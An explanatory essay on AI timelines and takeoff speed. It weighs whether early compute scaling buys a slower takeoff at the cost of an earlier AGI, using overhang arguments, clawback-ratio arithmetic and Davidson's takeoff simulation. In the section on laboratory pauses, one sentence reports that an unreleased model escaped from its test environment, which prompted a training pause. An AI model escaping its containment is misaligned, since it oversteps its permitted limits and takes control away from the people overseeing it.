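# Estimating whether scaling AI now buys a smoother takeoff at the price of an earlier one

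## What early scaling is supposed to trade

Developers build today's strongest artificial intelligence (AI) systems by training neural networks, programs that adjust themselves to fit very large amounts of data. Training takes a great deal of computation, or "compute", and much of the past decade's progress has come from using more of it, a practice developers call scaling. Many researchers expect scaling and better methods to lead eventually to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do essentially all cognitive work as well as a human professional. Some writers use the term "transformative AI" for roughly the same threshold.

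The timeline is the time from now until AGI, and takeoff is the period in which AI goes from having a large economic impact to AGI or beyond. In principle the two can vary independently, since AGI could arrive late and abruptly, or soon and gradually. Most people who worry about the dangers of advanced AI want a long timeline and a slow takeoff, because both leave time to make the systems safe and to write laws for them.

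Heavy spending on compute today probably brings AGI closer. It may also make the takeoff slower by using up room for rapid growth that developers would otherwise exploit later, when AI systems are more dangerous. Whether a slower takeoff is worth an earlier AGI depends on the size of each effect.

### Where effective compute comes from

Researchers usually measure the input to AI progress as effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. A training method that reaches the same capability with half the computation doubles the effective compute of every existing chip. Tom Davidson, who modelled takeoff for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, measured effective compute relative to the algorithms of 2020. Davidson assumed that some amount of compute would have been enough to train AGI with those algorithms, and counted later algorithmic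 gains as progress towards that amount.

Physical computation is itself a product of two things, the money spent and the computation that each dollar buys. So there are three factors:

effective compute = dollars spent × computation per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

Growth in such a product is easiest to count in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten, because the OOMs from each source can be added. If a developer spends ten times as much on chips that provide twice the compute per dollar, and uses algorithms that are three times as efficient, effective compute rises sixtyfold, or about 1.8 OOMs, of which one comes from the extra spending.

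Of the three, spending can grow fastest. A company or government can decide within months to devote ten times as much money to its largest training run, if the chips already exist and it can buy, rent or reassign them. If they don't exist, much of the extra money just raises chip prices. Computation per dollar can't jump as quickly without a surprise in the underlying technology, because it depends on chip design and on factories that take years to build.

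It is harder to say how algorithms fit into this trade. In *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* (2023), Davidson guessed that software had supplied about half of the AI progress of the previous five years, counting data quality, prompting and the tools built around a model as well as training methods. Human researchers find such improvements at a fairly steady pace. Davidson thought the pace might rise tenfold once AI can do the research itself, though diminishing returns or other bottlenecks might prevent this. Algorithmic improvements that researchers could find quickly with enough effort are called software overhang.

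The case for early scaling depends on the first factor, spending on the largest training run, having a ceiling. Suppose it can grow a thousandfold, or three orders of magnitude (OOMs), before it reaches the most any company or country could afford. If developers use two of those OOMs while systems are still fairly harmless, only one remains for a sudden push later. If they use none, a frightened government or an excited investor could add all three in the middle of takeoff.

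### Two kinds of hardware overhang

A hardware overhang, or compute overhang, is compute that developers could quickly start using but have not yet used. Writers have used the term for two different things, and in *Taboo “compute overhang”* (2023), Zach Stein-Perlman objected to its loose use.

In the first sense, the overhang is how much larger the biggest training run could be. If the largest run so far used one per cent of the chips a determined developer could assemble, the overhang is a factor of a hundred, and the next system could be far more capable than the last.

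The second sense of "overhang" concerns what happens after training. Running a finished system takes much less computation than creating it, so the cluster that trained it can run many copies. For example, a training run of 10^27 operations over 100 days needs a cluster performing about 1.2 × 10^20 operations per second. If one copy of the finished system needs 10^15 operations per second, the same cluster can run over 100,000 copies the day training ends. These figures are only illustrative. A commenter on the blog of the research group AI Impacts wrote that one training run could take the world from nobody having a capability to anyone with the model's files running lots of copies, and added that this use of "overhang" had become less common.

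Early scaling can push the two in opposite directions. A developer that goes from using one per cent of the available chips to ten per cent cuts the first overhang from a hundredfold to tenfold. But the demand behind that growth also pays for new chips, most of which will still be in data centres when AGI arrives. Copies of the AGI running on those chips could do AI research and draw down the software overhang, so a larger stock of chips could make the last part of takeoff faster.

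New chips also restore some of the first overhang, because they raise the limit on how much compute a developer can assemble. So it matters whether "scaling" means using existing capacity or adding to it. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, sought funds for chip manufacturing, a participant in the *Sam Altman* thread on the forum LessWrong asked why someone worried about a compute overhang would want to speed up AI chip production.

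### Altman's claim and its steps

Altman himself raised the worry about overhang in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), where he wrote that the company prefers a gradual transition to AGI over a sudden one and thinks a slower takeoff is easier to make safe. A footnote divides the future into four quadrants, with short or long timelines and slow or fast takeoff, and reports that many at OpenAI think the quadrant with short timelines and slow takeoff is the safest. Altman wrote that shorter timelines seem "more amenable to coordination" and more likely to bring a slower takeoff "due to less of a compute overhang". The essay gives no estimate of how much smaller the overhang or how much slower the takeoff would be. But it also suggests that the most advanced projects may at some point need to agree to limit the growth of compute used for new models.

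Readers immediately disagreed about what the overhang clause meant. One contributor to the LessWrong thread thought it was backwards, because if AGI comes very soon, developers will still have plenty of room to scale up, which is a large overhang. Another replied that Altman must have been thinking of delay. If everyone stopped work on AGI for ten years, hardware would improve so much that the eventual system might run on a small cluster or even a laptop. These readings are compatible, because the first concerns how much room to scale up remains when AGI arrives, and the second concerns hardware improvements that accumulate while nobody is using them for AGI.

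The fullest attempt to spell out the reasoning came a few months later from Rose Hadshar and a co-author, neither of whom worked at OpenAI. In *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* (2023) they tried to state the case as Altman would. They also wrote that neither of them "fully buys" it. They broke it into four claims:

1. A slow, continuous takeoff is safer than a fast, discontinuous one.
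2. A slow, continuous takeoff is more likely if timelines are short.
3. Time during takeoff is worth more than time before it.
4. People can get through a short timeline and a slow takeoff safely.

Hadshar and the co-author support the first claim by pointing to the time institutions need to respond, and to a plan in which developers use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe. The plan works only if the next generation is not too far ahead. The fourth claim depends mostly on how hard it is to make AI systems reliably do what their developers intend, and Hadshar and the co-author call it the part they understand least.

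The second claim rests on two separate arguments. The first is that coordination was easier in 2023, when the leading laboratories were few, all Western, mostly open about their concern over risk, and easy to spot because they needed so much compute. The second is that the overhang is plausibly lower now than it will be later. It could grow if chip technology jumps, if a flood of capital arrives, or if a government bans large training runs for some years while chips keep improving, then lifts the ban. According to a footnote, this might not hold if the race between developers intensifies.

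Hadshar and a co-author accept that a long timeline with an equally slow takeoff would be better still. It would give just as much time during takeoff and more before it. The case for scaling early therefore depends on the third claim, under which losing a year now might gain something more valuable later. During takeoff, safety researchers could run experiments on very powerful systems, and governments, which tend to regulate in response to events, would have events to respond to. Hadshar and the co-author think the trade looks best if using up the overhang speeds up timelines only moderately, or if it can lengthen takeoff significantly, but they put no number on either effect.

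A commenter on the post objected that nobody can choose a slow takeoff, because its speed depends mostly on the technology. Hadshar agreed, and replied that important actors probably have more direct control over timelines than over takeoff speed. That concession is awkward for the argument, because developers can fairly reliably bring about an earlier takeoff, but whether it is also smoother depends on facts about AI that they do not control.

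### Timeline cost and smoothing benefit

The phrase "more likely if timelines are short" can also mislead, because worlds with short timelines differ from worlds with long ones in many ways besides how much developers spend. If AGI needs little compute, it will come early, while developers could still spend much more, and its takeoff may be fast. If it needs a great deal, it will come late, perhaps after spending has hit its ceiling. To see what extra scaling does, one has to compare the same world with and without it, holding the difficulty of AGI fixed.

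The trade consists of two differences between those worlds. The timeline cost is how many years earlier AGI arrives, or takeoff starts, with the extra scaling. The smoothing benefit is how many years longer takeoff lasts, or how much lower its peak growth rate is, with the extra scaling.

Suppose that without extra scaling takeoff starts in year 6 and AGI arrives in year 9. With it, takeoff starts in year 4 and AGI arrives in year 8. The timeline cost is two years if one counts to the start of takeoff and one year if one counts to AGI, so an estimate means little until its author has said which. Takeoff has grown from three years to four, a smoothing benefit of one year. Measured as a duration, the benefit is always the difference between the two costs:

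years added to takeoff = years by which its start moves forward − years by which AGI moves forward

So extra scaling lengthens takeoff only if it brings the start forward by more than the end. If AGI had also come two years earlier, in year 7, takeoff would still have lasted three years, and the world would have lost two years of time before AGI without gaining a longer takeoff. If AGI had come in year 6, takeoff would have shrunk to two years.

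The clawback ratio, *r*, is the number of years gained during takeoff for each year lost before it. It is one half in the first example, zero in the second, and minus one half in the third. Whether gaining half a year makes up for losing one depends on *v*, the value of a year during takeoff relative to a year before it.

### What counts as a smooth takeoff

Writers define the start and end of takeoff differently. In Altman's footnote, takeoff runs from the first AGI to its more powerful successors, and LessWrong's reference page *AI Takeoff* also starts it at about human level. Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023) instead asks whether AI nearly as capable as humans would exist many years before human-level AI. The resulting model focuses on the period between AI that can do 20% of cognitive work, by economic value, and AI that can do all of it.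 A result about that period does not necessarily apply to the years after AGI, which Altman wrote about.

A takeoff can be continuous and still fast. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, where each point is only slightly higher than the next but the slope is too steep to ski safely. Using up overhang could remove a sudden jump and still leave progress very fast.

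Even with the endpoints fixed, there are at least three ways to measure how smooth a takeoff is. Two of them are duration and peak growth in effective compute, meaning the most OOMs gained in any one year. The same policy can make takeoff smoother by one measure and less smooth by the other. Suppose that takeoff requires four OOMs. Without extra scaling, developers cover them at a steady rate in three years, about 1.3 a year. With extra scaling, takeoff lasts four years, but growth is half an OOM in each of the first three and 2.5 in the last, when a large stock of chips starts running AI researchers. The policy lengthens takeoff by a year but nearly doubles peak growth, and the peak comes in the most dangerous year. A legislature that needs time to pass a law might prefer the longer takeoff, while a laboratory that relies on each model to check the next would be better off with the shorter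 one.

The third measure is peak growth in gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a similar economic test in *Arguments about fast takeoff* (2018), which counts takeoff as slow if the economy doubles over some four-year interval before it doubles over any one-year interval. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, which is within the 10–30% that a textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, gives as a possible sign of slow takeoff.

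Statisticians already measure GDP, and it is closer than effective compute to what most people would notice. But it depends on how quickly firms adopt AI, on regulation, and on how much work still needs human labor, so it can lag well behind what AI can do. It also might not reflect a takeoff at all. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky expected world GDP to stay roughly on trend until an abrupt end. On that view, AI could go from modestly useful to superhuman inside a few laboratories before the rest of the economy had time to use it, and peak GDP growth would look the same with or without extra scaling.

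## Simple arithmetic models of early and late spending

In the simplest model of AI progress, effective compute grows by the same factor every year. Extra scaling then makes takeoff earlier but no smoother, for a reason that came out in a public argument in 2023.

The argument began with *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), a post by the London AI safety company Conjecture that attacked common justifications for making AI more capable. One was that such work does little harm if somebody else would soon have done it. Conjecture replied that few researchers work at the frontier, so even obvious ideas can go unpursued for a long time, and that a small gain made slightly sooner still compounds. The post included a hypothetical graph of two exponential curves, one starting slightly higher. The gap between them widened, and the higher curve crossed a red line marking the first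 lethal AGI much sooner.

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, objected that compounding does not add to the speedup. If capabilities grow exponentially, he argued, a gain brings AGI forward only by the time the rest of the field would have taken to make it. Shah also pointed out that the "small" increase in the graph was equivalent to between a third and a half of all the time left before the catastrophe.

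### A one-off gain on an exponential

The algebra takes two lines. Let *C*₀ be today's effective compute, *k* its growth rate and *t* the number of years from now, and suppose that a one-off gain multiplies effective compute by *m*:

without the gain: *C*(*t*) = *C*₀ e^(*kt*)

with the gain: *C*(*t*) = *m* *C*₀ e^(*kt*) = *C*₀ e^(*k*(*t* + ln *m* / *k*))

The new curve is the old one shifted earlier by (ln *m*)/*k* years, so every later milestone arrives that much sooner, whether it was two years away or thirty. If effective compute grows by *g* OOMs a year, a one-off gain of *s* OOMs brings every later milestone forward by *s*/*g* years. At 0.4 OOMs a year, a sudden doubling (0.3 OOMs) brings them forward by about nine months.

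Conjecture defended the graph with an example about money. If a discovery brings an extra $2 billion of investment into AI, and investment compounds at 20% a year, the extra amount will be far more than $2 billion ten years later (about $12 billion). But if investors had already put in $20 billion, the discovery raises the total by a tenth, which is about six months' growth at 20% a year. Ten years later, the total is still a tenth larger and still six months ahead. The gap in dollars has grown sixfold, but only the lead in time affects when AGI arrives.

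A one-off gain brings the start and end of takeoff forward by the same *s*/*g* years, because both are milestones on the curve. Takeoff therefore lasts as long as before, and the clawback ratio *r*, the years gained during takeoff for each year lost before it, is zero.

One participant in the discussion wondered whether early gains might matter more if growth were hyperbolic, meaning that the growth rate itself rises as AI improves. In one respect they do, because in the standard hyperbolic model, doubling the current level halves the time left until growth becomes infinite. A doubling therefore saves ten years when 20 are left, but only two when four are left. Shah's rule still holds, because with 20 years left the field would have needed ten years to double its level anyway. Takeoff also lasts as long as before, since getting from one level to another takes the same time however developers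 reached the lower one. This is true of any model in which the speed of progress depends only on the level already reached.

Early scaling can lengthen takeoff only if it uses up something developers would otherwise have used later. The history of other technologies shows little sign of this. A researcher at AI Impacts said in the same discussion that, in a preliminary look at past advances, large advances seemed to have no effect on the rate of progress afterwards. This is weak evidence, because the dataset was small and the statistics were informal. Most of the trends were also close to exponential, and a technology nearing the limits of its current approach might behave differently.

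Conjecture's post also disputed the overhang argument. Paul Christiano had written that if researchers avoided one useful training method, people would underestimate AI for longer, and progress would be slower now but "faster and more abrupt" later. Conjecture answered that nobody can clearly separate removing an overhang from discovering a new capability, since both advance the field. Its example was chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user gets a model to write out intermediate steps before answering. A small group around the text game AI Dungeon knew the technique for some years before it became widely known and laboratories began training models to use it. Conjecture believed that this delay had greatly slowed progress, and Shah asked why.

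The effect of chain-of-thought prompting's slow spread depends on what the rest of the field was doing in the meantime. If later advances had to wait for the technique, its slow spread delayed all of them and gave the world some extra time. But if researchers made those advances anyway and added the technique once they heard of it, the delay gave the world almost no extra time and made progress more abrupt when it ended.

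### Catching up or resuming

In AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023), Zach Stein-Perlman posed the same problem for a leading laboratory that stops increasing the size of its training runs and later starts again. He considered two simplified cases. In the catch-up case, the laboratory returns to an underlying curve of progress once it is free to. In the resume case, it continues at the old rate from where it stopped, so the pause delays all later progress by its full length.

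Suppose the pause lasts two years and the old rate was 0.4 OOM a year, which leaves the laboratory 0.8 OOM behind. If it resumes at the old rate, it stays 0.8 OOM behind and reaches AGI two years later than it would have without the pause. If it can add 0.3 OOM a year to the old rate, it closes the gap in two years and eight months. It then reaches AGI on the original date, but it makes more than four and a half years' worth of normal progress in those 32 months.

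The alternative to this pause is scaling now, so the two cases favor opposite choices. If progress resumes after the pause without catching up, each year of pause delays AGI by a year, and a laboratory that scales instead loses that year without any benefit. If the laboratory catches up before AGI, the pause doesn't delay AGI and compresses the same progress into a shorter and possibly more dangerous period.

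Stein-Perlman expected the truth to lie somewhere in between, but wrote that he did not know where. A laboratory learns by doing, so a training run of 10^28 operations would go better if the same people had completed one of 10^27 a year earlier. AI progress also speeds up further progress, because better models bring in revenue that pays for larger runs, attract investors and researchers, produce useful data and accelerate research. A laboratory that pauses loses some of these benefits, so it should come back below the old curve. Stein-Perlman noted that frightening capabilities might instead lead governments or companies to hold back, but he judged that on balance the feedback speeds progress up.

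He also suggested asking how much weaker than GPT-4 a model would have been if someone had trained it with the same amount of compute in 2018. The answer would help to show where the truth lies between the two cases. If the model would have been only slightly weaker, capability mostly follows compute, and a laboratory that has fallen behind can catch up by buying more of it. A sudden increase in compute achieves less if the model would have been much weaker.

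The catch-up case also depends on the restriction ending abruptly. If a government caps training runs and keeps the cap, or raises it gradually, laboratories cannot suddenly scale up.

In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger looked for historical evidence on whether technologies usually catch up after a pause. He searched several hundred graphs for cases where an outside event had stopped progress, the technology's main input had kept improving, and growth had then quickly returned to its old trend. He found one partial match, the land speed record. Nobody broke the record between 1939 and 1947, and it rose little until 1963, when cars with jet engines began to compete for it. Engineers had developed those engines for aircraft in the meantime. The record then rose very quickly for two years but did not quite reach the pre-war trend.

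From this Heninger concluded that AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate after a ban, because governments rarely lift restrictions completely, investors and talented people move to other fields, and chipmakers have less reason to improve AI chips when their main customers can't use them. Record-breaking cars, by contrast, made up almost none of the market for jet engines, so engine makers kept improving them regardless.

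These reasons apply much better to a long worldwide ban than to one laboratory that stops on its own for a few weeks. That laboratory keeps most of its staff and investors, and its competitors continue to pay for better chips. Heninger's result is therefore not evidence that a short voluntary pause delays AGI by the full length of the pause.

OpenAI tried a pause of this kind in August 2026. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment. 刘 (2026) reported in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that for two weeks OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on its latest models intended for release. It then restarted some of the work but kept its largest planned run on hold, and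 used smaller runs to study how the models behaved. Altman still expected to release new models soon, and said the pause would affect later releases.

Anthropic followed in November. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei called the delay very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

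Six weeks may well be substantial for the race, but it is too short to test either of Stein-Perlman's cases. At 0.4 OOM a year, it amounts to about 0.05 OOM, or 11% more effective compute, and a laboratory that could add 0.3 OOM a year would make that up in eight weeks. The difference is too small to distinguish from the ordinary variation between successive models. Altman's comment about later releases fits the resume case, but a release can also slip by a few weeks without a lasting effect on later ones.

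### One spare OOM, used early or late

A worked example helps show what determines whether the trade is net positive or negative. The numbers are illustrative, though the growth rates come from a rough calculation Davidson made before running a full simulation.

Suppose AGI is 8 OOMs of effective compute away and takeoff is the last 4 of them. Better chips, better algorithms and steadily rising budgets together add 0.4 OOM a year. Developers can also gain one extra OOM, only once, by giving the largest training run ten times its present share of the world's AI chips. While that share is rising, it adds another 0.3 OOM a year, so the increase takes three years and four months.

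If developers save the spare OOM for takeoff, they cover the first 4 OOMs at 0.4 a year and takeoff starts in year 10. Growth then rises to 0.7 OOM a year for three years and four months, which covers 2.33 OOMs. The remaining 1.67 OOMs take another four years and two months at 0.4 a year. Takeoff lasts 7.5 years and AGI arrives in year 17.5.

If they use it now, the fast period comes first and takeoff starts in year 7.5. Nothing is left to speed up the last 4 OOMs, which take ten years at 0.4 OOMs a year. AGI again arrives in year 17.5.

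| When developers use the spare OOM | Takeoff starts | AGI arrives | Takeoff lasts | Fastest growth in takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| During takeoff | Year 10 | Year 17.5 | 7.5 years | 0.7 OOM a year |
| Now | Year 7.5 | Year 17.5 | 10 years | 0.4 OOM a year |
| Never | Year 10 | Year 20 | 10 years | 0.4 OOM a year |

AGI arrives in the same year in the first two rows because the date depends only on the total. If *T* is that year, then 0.4*T* + 1 = 8 and *T* = 17.5, no matter when developers use the spare OOM, as long as they finish using it before AGI.

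Compared with saving the OOM for takeoff, using it now starts takeoff 2.5 years earlier and makes it 2.5 years longer, so *r* = 2.5/2.5 = 1. It also cuts the fastest growth during takeoff from 5x to 2.5x per year. This is about as favourable as the case for early scaling gets, because the world spends the extra takeoff years with powerful but still limited systems, and AGI comes no sooner.

Now suppose that developers would never have used the spare OOM before AGI, perhaps because serving customers would always have paid better than a giant training run, or perhaps because a government would have capped the size of runs. Without early scaling, takeoff would have started in year 10 and AGI would have come in year 20. Using the OOM now moves those dates to year 7.5 and year 17.5. AGI comes 2.5 years earlier and takeoff still lasts ten years, so *r* = 0/2.5 = 0, as with the pure exponential.

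Developers do the same thing today in both comparisons, but the answer changes from one to zero because of what they would have done years later. The estimate therefore requires both measuring the spare capacity and judging whether anyone would have used it before AGI.

They might have used part of it. Let *f* be the fraction of the spare OOM that developers would have used during takeoff if they had not used it now. AGI would then have arrived in year (8 − *f*)/0.4, or 20 − 2.5*f*. Early scaling brings AGI forward to year 17.5, which is 2.5 − 2.5*f* years sooner, and brings the start of takeoff forward by 2.5 years. The gain in takeoff is the difference between them:

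*r* = [2.5 − (2.5 − 2.5*f*)] / 2.5 = *f*

In this model, the clawback ratio *r* equals *f*, the fraction of the room that developers would have used up during takeoff anyway. Christiano's guess that *r* is about one half would mean that they would have used up about half of it. The growth rates cancel out, so doubling the assumed rate of progress halves the time to each date but leaves *r* unchanged. One can also read *f* as a probability. If there is a 30% chance of a late sprint that uses the whole OOM, early scaling lengthens takeoff by an average of 0.3 years for each year it removes from the time before takeoff.

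Developers who start a sprint late may reach AGI before they use all the room to scale. Say that they wait until AGI is only one OOM away, in year 17.5, and a frightened government then pays for the largest run it can. At 0.7 OOM a year, they reach AGI in about 17 months and use only 0.43 of the spare OOM, so *r* is 0.43. Early scaling would have added just over a year to takeoff and brought AGI forward by nearly a year and a half. That looks like a poor trade in years, but early scaling would also have prevented a burst of growth in the last 17 months before AGI, when a burst is probably most dangerous.

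Takeoff can contain an even sharper jump without any change in its duration. If developers could use the whole spare OOM overnight at the start of takeoff, the remaining 3 OOMs would take 7.5 years and every date in the table would stay the same. But a safety team would face a system trained with ten times the effective compute of the one it had studied the day before.

Another possibility, close to the argument that Conjecture was attacking, is that developers would use the spare OOM a few years from now, well before takeoff, whatever anyone does today. If they would otherwise start in year 3 and finish in year 6, takeoff would run from year 7.5 to year 17.5 with or without extra scaling now. The extra scaling would make takeoff neither earlier nor smoother, though more capable systems would arrive sooner in the next few years.

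All these results assume that background growth stays at 0.4 OOM a year whatever developers do now. If early scaling raises that rate, for instance by drawing in competitors, AGI arrives before year 17.5. If the increase is large enough, takeoff is also shorter than it would have been if developers had waited.

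## Davidson's simulation of investment, automation and takeoff

The worked example above held background growth at 0.4 OOM a year whatever developers did. But growth depends on investment in AI and on how much of the research AI can already do, and early scaling could raise both. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model simulates these effects together.

*Description of the Full Takeoff Model* explains that Davidson's simulation combines two older lines of work. One is Bio Anchors, a framework in which the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train AGI, partly from comparisons with brains. The other is a family of economic models in which machines gradually take over people's tasks. The research group Epoch AI wrote the code and ran the simulations. It also built an online version that lets readers change the inputs, and introduced it in *An Interactive Model of AI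 Takeoff Speeds*.

### The distance from 20% to 100%

In this model, takeoff runs from the point where AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to the point where it could automate all of them. Davidson weights the tasks by what people earned from them in 2020. "Readily" means that firms could profitably fit the AI into their work within a year if they prioritized it, and that there are enough chips to run the copies needed to replace the workers. Because the definition depends on what AI could do, takeoff can start before firms have changed much. Davidson estimates that automating the first 20% would be worth roughly $10 trillion a year.

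The length of takeoff then depends on a distance and the speed of crossing it. The distance is the increase in effective compute needed to go from training AI that can do 20% of the tasks to training AGI. Davidson's best guess is 4 OOMs, with anything from 1 to 8 plausible. In the central run, training the 20% system takes 10^32 operations with 2020 algorithms, and training AGI takes 10^36.

The evidence for this gap is thin, and parts of it suggest quite different sizes. In the full *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson estimates that GPT-3 took about 2.5 OOMs more effective compute than GPT-2. Two more improvements of that size might take AI from doing a fifth of language tasks to doing all of them, which suggests a gap of about 5 OOMs.

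Human brains suggest a smaller gap. Studies find that a 10% larger brain goes with about 4.5 more IQ points, and if that held over a much wider range, a brain ten times as large would add about 110 points. A neural network ten times as large needs about a hundred times the training compute, so 2 OOMs might be enough to go from an IQ of 45 to 155. But this treats intelligence as a single scale, and computers have never been equally good at everything. A calculator can multiply seven-digit numbers, which is beyond someone with an IQ of 45. AI could similarly automate the easiest fifth of cognitive work long before the rest.

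Practical difficulties, however, suggest a smaller gap. Automating part of a job is often awkward because someone has to prepare the work for the AI and fit the results back in. If AI does little paid work until it can do nearly the whole job, the first 20% arrives late and the gap is small. Davidson's estimate of 4 OOMs is a judgement about how to weigh these considerations, and it affects the results more than almost any other input.

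### Investment after the wake-up

The speed is the growth of effective compute in the largest training run. As in the first section, this is a product of spending, computation per dollar and algorithmic efficiency. Davidson then splits spending into two parts:

spending on the largest run = world spending on AI chips × share of those chips in the largest run

Global spending on chips can grow only as fast as chip production, but one buyer can increase its share much faster by taking chips from other uses.

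All of these grow fairly slowly until what Davidson calls "wake up", when governments, investors and large companies grasp how much advanced AI could be worth. In the best-guess run, this happens when AI could readily automate 6% of tasks. World spending on chips then doubles about every three years. The *Takeoff speeds report* bases this rate on the recent growth of the chipmaker TSMC, on wartime munitions production and on how long it takes to build a chip factory. The report calls the numbers in this part of the model "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data".

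Davidson models progress in chips and algorithms with a semi-endogenous growth model, in which each doubling of cumulative research spending produces a certain number of doublings in performance. That number falls as technology nears its physical limits. Between 2006 and 2022, cumulative spending on chip research grew by about 5.4% a year and the computation per dollar of graphics chips grew by 28% a year, so each doubling of spending brought about five doublings of performance.

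The equivalent figure for algorithms is less certain. Researchers had doubled the efficiency of image recognition on a standard benchmark every 16 months, while spending on computer vision research grew by about 20% a year. That would mean 2.5 doublings of efficiency for each doubling of research. Davidson halved that figure to 1.25, mainly because researchers get quick feedback on a benchmark and would probably make slower progress on something nobody has built before.

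After the wake-up, spending on algorithm research grows by about 25% a year and efficiency doubles every 2.2 years. Chips respond more slowly. If growth in annual research spending jumps from 5% to 17%, growth in cumulative spending takes about eight years to pass 10%.

The last section's growth rates come from a rough sum of these sources, which gives about 0.7 OOM a year while the share of chips is rising and 0.4 after that. (Davidson's figures for the share's annual growth range from a doubling to a tripling, but the OOM totals fit a doubling.) If the share supplies one of the 4 OOMs, the other three take about 7.5 years at 0.4 a year, which Davidson rounds to 8. A gap of 2 OOMs would take less than three years, because the rising share would supply nearly half of it.

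### Automation and the length of takeoff

The rough calculation leaves out the AI systems themselves, which could do some of the research. In a simplified version of the model, the research input depends on the number of human researchers (*L*), the effective compute that runs AI researchers (*C*) and the fraction of research tasks that AI has automated (*f*):

research input = *L*^(1−*f*) × *C*^*f*

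Research output depends only on the number of people when no tasks are automated, and only on compute, which grows much faster than the research workforce, when all of them are. Automation matters little at first, but it adds more to the growth of research than hiring does once AI has taken over about a quarter of the tasks. Better AI then automates more tasks, with more copies working on each, and the additional research improves AI further.

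The full model also includes bottlenecks, because more AI work on some tasks can't fully make up for slow human work on the others. Suppose AI automates half of all tasks. People can then concentrate on the other half, which at least doubles output. Running more AIs raises output further, but under Davidson's best guess, output never exceeds eight times the original level.

These additions change the estimate a good deal:

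| Calculation | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|
| Rising investment only, rough sum | About 8 years |
| Rising investment only, with more bottlenecks and delays | About 12 years |
| Full model with best-guess inputs | About 5 years |
| Median of 10,000 runs with varied inputs | About 3 years |

So automation shortens takeoff by a factor of about 2.5. The last row comes from a Monte Carlo analysis, in which Epoch AI drew the inputs at random from the ranges Davidson thought plausible. The median takeoff was 2.9 years, with a tenth of the runs taking less than 0.8 years and a tenth taking more than 12.5. The median is below five years partly because the typical gap in these runs was 3.3 OOMs, and partly because AI research may be easier to automate than other work, in which case AI would already be doing much of the research when takeoff began.

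Davidson's own median was also three years, but he put more weight on very short and very long takeoffs than the simulation did. AI might improve in a sudden jump, which the model excludes. It might also improve more slowly than in the model, which ignores the time it takes to gather data, deploy new systems and move workers to other tasks. One argument for a slow takeoff is that AI took decades to go from amateur to champion level at chess and Go. Davidson replied that investment in those programs grew more slowly and that they did nothing to speed up AI research.

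Most of the growth comes shortly before full automation. Five years before, the median doubling time for the efficiency of algorithms is 2.4 years. It falls to 1.2 years with two years left, and to 0.2 years, or about ten weeks, with one year left. Computation per dollar follows a similar path, and its median doubling time with one year left is 0.3 years. Together, these final rates add about 2.5 orders of magnitude a year, although the two medians may come from different runs.

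This matters for early scaling because a rising share of chips adds only about 0.3 OOM a year at Davidson's central rate. If developers raised the share as far as it could go before takeoff, peak growth in effective compute would fall by only about a tenth, though takeoff might last noticeably longer. Early scaling would lower the peak much more if someone could otherwise raise the share very suddenly.

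### Where the hardware overhang is

Hardware overhang in the first sense, how much larger the biggest run could be, is the room left to raise the share of the world's computing capacity that one run uses. For the *Takeoff speeds report*, the researcher Drew Lohn estimated that the world's separate graphics chips could perform about 2 × 10^28 operations running nonstop for a year. Including the weaker processors in phones and other devices raised the estimate to 2 × 10^29. Davidson thought one training run could realistically use about a tenth of the total, for instance by using 30% of the world's capacity for four months. The largest publicly known run in mid-2022 had used about 2 × 10^24 operations, so by these estimates the largest run could grow by 3 to 4 OOMs.

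Davidson expected much of that room to disappear before takeoff. He forecast that spending on the largest run would grow about 400-fold by 2030, from roughly $10 million to $4 billion, while the world's supply of suitable computation would grow perhaps fivefold. The largest run's share of that supply would therefore rise about 80-fold, or nearly 2 OOMs, leaving only 1 to 2 OOMs of room. A later section compares this forecast with current data.

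The baseline in this model already includes a lot of early scaling. Developers would have used those first 2 OOMs before takeoff, so using them a few years sooner doesn't make takeoff longer. Only using the last 1 or 2 OOMs early can do that, and developers would use some of those before takeoff too, because the wake-up comes at 6% of tasks and takeoff starts at 20%.

The second kind of overhang is chips that could run copies of a finished system. With the model's central inputs, there is enough computation to run about 10 trillion copies of AGI by the time anyone has trained it. Developers might reach AGI sooner, because a weaker system can often match a stronger one if it has much more time to work on each problem. When Davidson added this option to the model, AGI arrived about five years earlier. Larger training runs today don't shrink this overhang, and the extra chips that developers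 buy for them may add to it.

The fastest takeoffs happen when the gap is small and there is plenty of room to raise the share. Davidson imagines a single large buyer making a deal with TSMC or the chip designer Nvidia for most of a year's output, and using it for a training run a hundred times larger than any before. If the gap is 2 OOMs or less, that run alone could take AI from being able to do a fifth of cognitive work to AGI. Davidson thought a hundredfold increase within a year was conceivable, but that it would more likely take several years because training one system across so many chips is difficult.

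### What this implies for the trade

The *Takeoff speeds report* points out that early scaling would rule out such a sudden jump. Davidson called this "counter-intuitive" and did not conclude that developers should scale early. His main reason, given in a footnote, is that larger runs today might cause the wake-up and bring AGI forward by many years.

Davidson's growth rates give a rough idea of how good the trade could be. Suppose the gap is 2 OOMs, a determined buyer could raise the share by 2 OOMs in a year, and everything else adds 0.4 OOMs a year. Takeoff would then last ten months. If developers had used up the 2 OOMs of room beforehand, takeoff would have started five years earlier and lasted five years. AGI would have come only ten months sooner, so the clawback ratio *r* is 0.83.

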